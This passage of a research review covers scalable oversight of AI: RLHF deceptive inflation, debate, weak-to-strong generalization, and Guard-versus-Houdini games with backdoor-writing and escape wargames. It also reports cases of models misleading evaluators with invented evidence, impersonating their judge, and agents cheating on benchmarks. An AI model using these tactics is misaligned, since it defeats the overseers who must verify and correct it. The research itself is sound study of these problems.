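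| Assistant's choice | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When a task has a 50% chance of success, the assistant should attempt it and show any errors, but training teaches it to hide them, a behavior called deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, because hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant once her suspicion exceeds five sixths (about 83%).

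When an installation is unlikely to succeed, the assistant should stop. But stopping leaves a blank log, which the suspicious evaluator takes for a hidden failure. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, a behavior called overjustification. A more trusting evaluator would not help, because attempting the installation and hiding any errors always looks better than stopping. It leaves the same blank log if the installation fails and an impressive one if it succeeds.

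Lang and colleagues show that if the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no fixed level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour. This failure is structural by the substitution test. In the coin-toss case, an evaluator with better judgement about blank logs would have succeeded, so the same design can produce both structural failures and failures due to a poor overseer.

Developers could also change the training method to account for what the evaluator cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF had failed. The adjusted method found the best behaviour in three of them, though they consider one of those successes lucky. It failed in the fourth, the coin-toss case, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. The evaluator's choices therefore cannot be used to work out how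 she values each of those two outcomes.

### Asking the system what it knows

The evaluator could ask the assistant whether the installation had failed. Getting a truthful answer is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues described in a 2021 report. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, where a thief might tamper with the camera. The trainers ask whether the diamond is still there and reward the answers they judge to be right.

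A system could do well in this training either by reporting what it has worked out about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two strategies give the same answers wherever the trainers know the truth, so the rewards there cannot favour honesty. Where the trainers are wrong, predicting their beliefs earns more reward. If they misjudge 20 of 1,000 training questions, a truthful system scores 980 and one that predicts their beliefs scores 1,000.

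Better trainers would make fewer mistakes, but a system that knows more than the best of them could still give different answers under the two strategies. The argument shows only that the rewards cannot rule out the dishonest strategy, not that training will produce it. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

Even an honest system helps overseers only if they ask it the right questions. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that overseers won't know what to ask a system much more intelligent than they are. Buck replied in the comments that they could ask general questions, such as whether they would be happy with the results of a plan, and repeat them every five minutes. johnswentworth answered that this question would miss effects that people would dislike but never notice.

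Another commenter, William_S, suggested rewarding a system for criticisms that make people unhappy with a proposed plan. The overseers would then not have to think of every question themselves. But the system could also earn rewards by turning people against good plans, so someone would have to answer its criticisms.

### Letting two systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge who could not work out the answer alone.

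Suppose one debater reports the result of a calculation with about a million steps, and the other disputes it. The first must state the intermediate result at the halfway point. The second then points to the half that contains the error, and they divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, offers a way to measure the gain from debate. A judge with limited time who receives a single written proof can check answers to the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The gain comes entirely from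 the design of the oversight, because the judge is no more knowledgeable in the second case than in the first.

Irving and his colleagues assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when that power is limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits all the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

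If each of six rounds has ten ranges and there is only one false branch, an honest debater who guesses has a one in a million chance of reaching the error. The judge would see much the same debate if the number really were prime.

In the proposed repair, the honest side no longer has to find the error. A prover breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then bets that the estimate for one of the smaller claims is too high or too low, and the size of the estimator's error determines the payment.

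If one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. A prover who picks one at random and bets that the estimate is too low wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so she doesn't benefit from hiding a flaw that she can't locate herself.

This protection against false claims may also leave the prover unable to defend some true ones. Suppose all ten claims are true and the main claim depends on every one of them. The estimator can deny the main claim while putting only 10% doubt on each of the ten, by pretending that exactly one is false. In a proof with 100 steps, 1% doubt on each would be enough.

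A claim about the majority of published studies is less sensitive to small doubts. If 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works, the estimator must discredit 20 of the 80 to remove the majority. That takes a 25% doubt about each of the 80, and the figure would be the same with a thousand times as many studies in the same proportion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small doubts about its parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. The guarantee for honest provers holds only if the argument is stable.

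Honest provers must also be able to answer the smaller claims they make, and the human must judge the last narrow question correctly. Training must reach an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as possible to the prover's settled strategy. Each round must also contain few smaller claims, because each additional claim raises the proof's bound on the estimator's computation roughly eightfold.

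The guarantee against false claims does not need stability, so the method errs towards rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. Both sides' rewards are correct on average over many questions, which is enough to favour honesty in training but does not ensure a correct verdict in every debate.

### A limit for every overseer

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) looks for limits that would apply even to ideal overseers. He assumes people and AI systems cooperate, reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. They start from different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity are close.

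His method needs at most about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages for one person, one AI system and one task, ignoring constant factors. D is the number of states the task could be in, ε is the disagreement they will tolerate, and δ is the chance that they fail to get within ε. A task with only 50 yes-or-no features has 2^50 states, or about a million billion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown earlier that the number of messages does not depend on D if both sides start from the same beliefs.

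The proof supports a weaker conclusion than Nayebi's claim that this is part of a basic barrier to alignment. The formula containing D is an upper limit for one method, so a faster method may exist. His lower limit applies to every method and grows with the number of tasks and participants, but it does not include D. For one person and one AI system who must agree to within 0.01 at least 95% of the time, the lower limit is 6 bits of communication per task. For a thousand unrelated tasks, it is 6,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

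The lower limit becomes a serious obstacle only when the number of tasks or participants is extremely large. It also assumes that the tasks have nothing in common, but settling one real task often helps an overseer with the next. And because the model only requires participants to agree, they could agree on something false.

### Whether a cleverer agent is worse for its principal

In 2019 Christiano described two ways AI could gradually go wrong. Society might become very good at pursuing what it can measure and lose control of the rest. Training might also produce systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually break down or turn against people.

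The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano was describing an ordinary agency problem. Economists measure the agent's advantage in such problems by its rent, which is what it gains beyond the minimum needed to get it to do the job. Hanson read Christiano as predicting that cleverer agents would extract rents so large that people would be worse off than if they had no agents, and he thought the large economic literature on agency gave no support for this.

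Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough. AI systems would grow richer by keeping some of what they produced, and people would grow richer too. The harm would come later, because people care about their share of influence over the future and might end up in conflict with the wealthy AI systems.

This answers Hanson's objection but doesn't show that people would lose control. If AI systems kept a tenth of all new wealth, people's share would fall only from 100% towards 90%. For people to lose control, the systems would also have to save or invest much more than people do, or use their wealth to take what people have.

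The economic literature supports Hanson less than he suggests, because most of its models assume a fully rational principal who knows everything the agent could do. A long search, which included asking contract theorists, turned up only two models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. According to the economist Takuro Yamashita, such models are rare because economists have had more reason to study other questions, such as how a firm exploits its customers' mistakes.

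The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example that such models leave out. People ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it develops a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. In a model where the principal rewards the result and has never thought of the catalyst, the disaster follows immediately from the assumptions. The economist Daniel Garrett suggests that this may be why the literature pays such cases little attention. The literature therefore cannot show how likely such cases are.

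Where standard models apply, they give reasons for both worry and hope. Rents tend to be larger when the task is complex and hard to monitor, and AI systems may take on many such tasks. But competition between agents reduces rents, and an AI system is much easier to copy than a skilled worker. Most of the models also assume that courts enforce contracts, which seems reasonable while AI systems are about as capable as people, but not if they become too powerful to punish.

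### What the proofs rest on

The first version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. A July 2026 revision corrects the theorem.

A correct theorem holds for every overseer who fits its assumptions, but whether real overseers fit them is an empirical question. Debate relies on a person to judge the last step, so its guarantee can fail if that person makes systematic mistakes there. Lang and colleagues' result covers every evaluator with a fixed belief about blank logs, but not one whose belief changes with what the assistant actually does. They show that an evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved would give feedback that rewarded the right behaviour. No company can hire such an evaluator, because companies collect feedback partly to find out how the assistant behaves.

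An evaluator could come closer by inspecting a sample of installations in full. In the coin-toss case, she might find that nearly every blank log concealed a failure. Her suspicion of blank logs would then rise above 83%, and further training would teach the assistant to show its errors. Any remaining blank logs would then come from installations without errors. If she became less suspicious as a result, training would reward hiding errors again, so she would have to keep inspecting. She can do that only if the company gives her the full records and the time to read them.

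## Studies that vary the ability of the overseer

AI researchers can repeat an oversight task under the same rules, first with a weak AI model as the overseer and then with a stronger one. Such comparisons take longer with human overseers and are harder to control.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models in place of people, and large ones in place of AI systems too capable for people to check. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

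PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task:

- On 22 language tests, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.
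- On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When supervisor and student were closer in size, the figure could exceed 40%.
- On predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a step in RLHF, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

Larger supervisors raised the PGR on the language tests and the chess puzzles, so the supervisor's ability mattered. The PGR can understate this effect, because a better supervisor also leaves a smaller gap to recover. Suppose a supervisor who scores 75% produces a student who scores 77%, and the best score is still 80%. The PGR falls to 0.4, even though this student scores seven percentage points higher than the 60% supervisor's student.

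The training method sometimes mattered more than the supervisor's ability. Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident answers when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80% without improving the supervisor. A chain of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one, worked well for chess but did little for the language tests and nothing for the preference task.

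A student trained on flawed labels for long enough begins to learn the flaws. On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the examples. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why overseeing superhuman systems may be harder than supervising the large models in their experiments. Those models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. Future systems will also probably have learned a great deal about how people think, so they may imitate a human overseer's mistakes more easily than the large models imitated a small model's.

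### What later work changed

The low PGR on preference tasks now looks less like a fixed limit. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better training methods. The supervisor and the student were both small, with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

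Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that several of the new methods drew on the student's existing knowledge. One compared the supervisor's labels with the student's own predictions, estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong, and corrected the labels. The supervisor stayed the same throughout, so its ability cannot explain why the researchers did not get past 0.23.

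However, the agents could have their predictions scored against correct answers as often as they liked, which an overseer of superhuman systems could not do. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the student ignore the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. The best method from the preference task reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, they found no improvement beyond noise.

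The outcome also depends on the student's earlier training, so the same overseer, under the same rules, can succeed with one student and fail with another. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a student cannot outdo a weak supervisor without pre-training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that learn to reason from scarce or faulty rewards. The models that failed had often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support those answers. More training on the same rewards was unlikely to help them, but training them on worked examples of reasoning before the reward training did help.

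Supervisors can also be hard to rank, because a less accurate one can be the better teacher. Suppose a student model estimates house prices from floor area alone. One supervisor makes large errors that depend on the colour of the front door, and another makes smaller errors by overvaluing big houses. Door colour has nothing to do with floor area, so the first supervisor's errors average out in the student's estimates, but the student learns from the second to overvalue big houses.

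In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that this can happen with linear learners, a simple class that includes ordinary regression. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also show that unlabelled data, however plentiful, may not be enough to identify which supervisor to trust, so someone has to supply some correct answers.

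Experiments with language models suggest the same thing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that student models gained most when they and their supervisors knew different things. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that a supervisor needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. More encouragingly, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that a strong model that learned how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors usually gave the most to the best one, without being told which one that was.

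### Games between an overseer and an escape artist

The supervisors in these experiments only provided labels, and the students were not trying to deceive them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied overseers whose opponents did try to deceive them. The researchers call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and had up to fourteen language models play both roles in four games.

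For each game, every model received one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two players determines the chance that either will win:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the lead is 800 points, it is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

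These ratings measure skill at a particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. They assumed that the two kinds of rating are related in three stages. Below a certain level of general ability, a model cannot play the game properly, and small improvements in general ability do not raise its game rating. Above that level, its game rating rises linearly with general ability. Once it plays as well as the game allows, its game rating stops rising. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

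The slope of the middle stage determines how much a better overseer helps. A Guard that is 400 points behind in a game has a 9% chance of winning. If it gains 200 points of general ability and the slope is 1, it also gains 200 points in the game, and its chance of winning rises to 24%. If the slope is 0.1, it gains only 20 points in the game, and its chance rises to 10%.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
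|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | Raises both ratings, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between answers that two models defend | Raises the judge's rating but not the debaters' | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Raises the Houdini's rating steeply and the Guard's only slightly | 10.0% |
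| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | Raises the Guard's rating but hardly the Houdini's | 9.4% |

The gap in the table is in general ability, so the results need not match the 9% from the formula. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks. Judges' ratings rose with their general ability on three sets of questions but barely rose on a fourth, BoolQ, even though the rules of the debate were the same.

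In Backdoor Code, a Houdini had to write a backdoor that passed the program's normal tests and produced a wrong output on an input the Houdini had chosen. If it failed in five attempts, the Guard won without having to detect anything. More capable Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The Guard was just as likely to spot a working backdoor from a capable model as one from a weak model. An overseer can therefore have a good record because the agent is not yet able to misbehave.

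### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table assume that developers may use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed.

Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Suppose also that the rules give the Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. If the first overseer supervises the final system directly, the Guard is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of winning. In a chain of four 200-point steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and has a 76% chance of winning. The chance that all four win is about 33%.

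Without the 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds about 1.0% of the time, and a chain of two 400-point steps does slightly worse, at 0.8%. Whether adding intermediate overseers helps therefore depends on how much the rules of the game favour the Guard.

These calculations treat the steps as independent. If one compromised model can mislead the next overseer, the true chances are lower. The estimates at 400 points also go beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines and assume they would not flatten.

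The games are also much simpler than real supervision. The researchers simulated deception by telling models to deceive, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI system had escaped. A model that can describe a clever escape may not be able to carry it out.

### When a stronger judge does worse

In *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) report debates in which they varied the judge and the debaters separately. The table gives the share of questions the judge got right in two of the pairings. GPT-4o is the stronger model.

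| Debater defending the right answer | Debater defending the wrong answer | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 67.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | 60.3% | 57.4% |

The stronger judge raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in one pairing and lowered it by about 3 in the other. Both changes helped the answer GPT-4o was defending. The 3-point drop could be chance, or the stronger judge may have favoured GPT-4o, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

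If the effects of skill and favouritism add up, the new judge's skill accounts for about 2 points and its favouritism for about 5. The favouritism helps when GPT-4o defends the right answer (2 + 5 = 7) and hurts when GPT-4o defends the wrong one (2 − 5 = −3). A company that replaced its AI reviewer with a stronger model could therefore lose accuracy if the new reviewer resembled the system under review.

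### People who work with AI systems

Human overseers can also make an AI system's results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better where people were stronger than the AI system, and worse where the AI system was stronger.

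In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so people must have overruled the AI system more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and the two together 90%, because people knew enough about birds to overrule the system at the right times.

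This pattern suggests that a more capable overseer helps, but the evidence mostly comes from comparing different tasks. Fake reviews may be hard for anyone to spot, in which case hiring better people would change little. Average accuracy can also favour a reviewer who misses most of the flaws, as the earlier example of 1,000 outputs showed.

A Norwegian trial compared people of different experience at the same task. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI aid can mark suspected polyps on the screen. The doctor still needs to be good at finding polyps, because otherwise nobody will notice the ones the aid misses.

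Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without the AI aid, then with it, then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers recorded how often the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more during an examination.

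With the aid, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, and all seven improved. The experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The two groups saw different patients, so their rates do not show which group was more skilled. The aid seems to have made up for a lack of experience, a benefit that a test on experienced doctors alone would have missed.

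### How relying on AI may erode skill

Using an AI aid for long enough may also change how well a doctor works without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an aid with those done, also without AI, in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

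The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, so the fall may have had another cause, such as differences between the patients in the two periods or seasonal variation in detection. The study also covered only a few months in one country.

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill after they took the aid away. The experienced doctors' detection rate was 28.3% in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. But a real loss is still possible, because the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall to about 23%. That would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different kinds of polyp.

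Using a model that allows for differences between doctors, the researchers found no lasting change in the inexperienced doctors' rate. The group's raw rate did rise from 31.9% in the first phase to 36.3% in the last, but the three of the seven doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. If every doctor had done the same share of the examinations as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30%.

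Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with an AI aid improved doctors' later performance. They studied only six endoscopists, so one or two unusually talented trainees could have made much of the difference. An aid might well teach beginners what to look for while making experts less attentive, but these studies are too small to establish either effect.

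If the Polish result does reflect a loss of skill, the arrangement itself made the doctors less competent. Replacing them with doctors from hospitals without AI might then help only temporarily, because the new doctors could lose skill too, just as a fresh reviewer eventually becomes as inattentive as a tired one.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends this concern to other professions. It argues that as an AI system improves, people hand more work over to it and get less practice at the judgement they need to check it. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, for example, may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The essay offers no new data, but it recommends that overseers regularly work without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

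In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors found a polyp in nearly 8 more examinations per hundred when they used the aid. If they practised without it one day in five, they would find one in about 1.5 fewer examinations per hundred than if they always used it. A hospital would have to weigh those missed polyps against a loss of skill whose size is still uncertain.

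## Studies that vary the arrangement and keep the overseer

Some researchers keep the same overseers, or the same kind of overseers, and change what they see, whom they hear from or what they are accountable for. If the results change, differences in the overseers' ability are unlikely to be the reason. Most of the AI experiments of this kind involve debate between two AI systems.

### One adviser or two

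*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer assigned to it. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read, while the debaters and consultants had the full text. Software marked genuine quotations from the stories as verified. In both arrangements, the judge received at most 900 words of argument.

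| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges came from one pool of 21 trained people, so the arrangement probably caused the ten-point gap between consultancy and debate. The judges' mistakes suggest how the gap arose. In consultancy, their most common mistake was failing to get the crucial quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debate, the opponent has a reason to supply those quotations. Most of the remaining errors in debate came from weak arguments by the debater with the right answer.

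*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Many people who use chatbots at work therefore have the weaker of the two arrangements.

### When debate does not help

Khan's judges could not see the evidence, so they could learn a lot from debaters who had seen it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested four AI models as judges on nine tasks, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing every case. In three tasks, only the debaters saw a source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

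Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. It did less well against a judge who simply answered the question alone:

- Where only the debaters had the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judges the text worked better still.
- On written questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it.
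- Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse on these questions when it judged debates between copies of itself.
- On questions about images, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, the difference could be due to chance.

Debate therefore helped little when the judge already had the evidence, and it could do harm when the judge was very weak or at least as strong as the debaters. The researchers also examined 12 logic questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got wrong as a judge. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case. The arrangement had supplied the information, so these look like failures of the judge's competence.

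Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the system argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges were about as likely to accept a consultant's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged that choice, judges accepted slightly fewer right answers and rejected many more wrong ones.

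Overall accuracy can hide this benefit. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. One judge always agrees with it and is right 84% of the time. Another accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the 16 wrong ones, so it is also right 84% of the time. If a developer used these verdicts for training, the first judge's verdicts would lead to rewards for 16 wrong answers and the second's for only 8.

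### Whether the judge checks the critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one system proposed an answer and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judges saw the whole task, either a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

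Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, though a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of them. Debate made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than under consultancy and rejected about as many right ones. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity, rather than just more suspicious.

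According to Elasky and colleagues, success requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. This explanation rests on only five pairings, so it could easily be incomplete. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which adds a mathematics task, describes the condition for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

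The more capable judges benefit from the critic, whereas in Russian procurement a rule favouring domestic goods lowered prices most under the least effective officials. In both cases the effect of the structure depends on the overseer's competence, but in opposite directions.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. An answer, one critique and a verdict gave most of the benefit with less effort, so a company might not need a full debate to check finished work.

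### Human judges and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. In the main comparison, each person chose between two statements, followed either a debate or a consultancy, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

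The rise with debate is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker because the two groups started so far apart. A group that began at 41.3% would rise to about 50% even if debate only confused people into guessing. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance with roughly a hundred people in each condition.

Reading debates on the same subjects affected AI judges very differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who tested debate with only one of these judges could conclude that it was helpful, useless or harmful, depending on which one.

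People's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps them judge accurately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptical ones.

### When verdicts become rewards

In training, the judge's verdicts change the system it assesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. In one arrangement, the judge read only the solution. In the other, a critic attacked the solution first and was rewarded more when the judge accepted solutions less often. The same model played both the solver and the critic.

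Without the critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who don't have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

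The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver began to exploit the judge sooner. But changing the rules to let the solver answer the critic made up for most of the judge's lost ability, bringing its accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone.

In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A word limit stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, training by debate will probably teach systems to exploit the judge. They tested only mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

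### The same evaluators before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects human evaluators. They recruited 35 people to check answers to reading questions and 10 students with Python experience to check programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

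The researchers counted false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates were comparable. When they trained the reading model with a reward based on people's judgements of similar answers, the evaluators' false approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward based on general preferences between chatbot replies, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On programming, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models hardly became more accurate.

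The tasks, time limits and pool of evaluators were the same throughout, so a lack of skill among the evaluators cannot explain the increase. The difference was that training had adjusted the model towards outputs people were likely to approve. After training, the model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the first reading task, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

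The programming experiment shows most clearly how the incentive worked. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones, and its code was less readable.

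The evaluators' limitations still mattered, because the model learned to exploit them during training. More thorough evaluators would have written harder tests, leaving the model less to exploit. More time might also have helped, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit. The experiment varied neither skill nor time, so it doesn't show how much either would have reduced the increase. It also used small models of about 7 billion parameters.

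A similar problem can affect explanations, because rewarding a model for passing a check on its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

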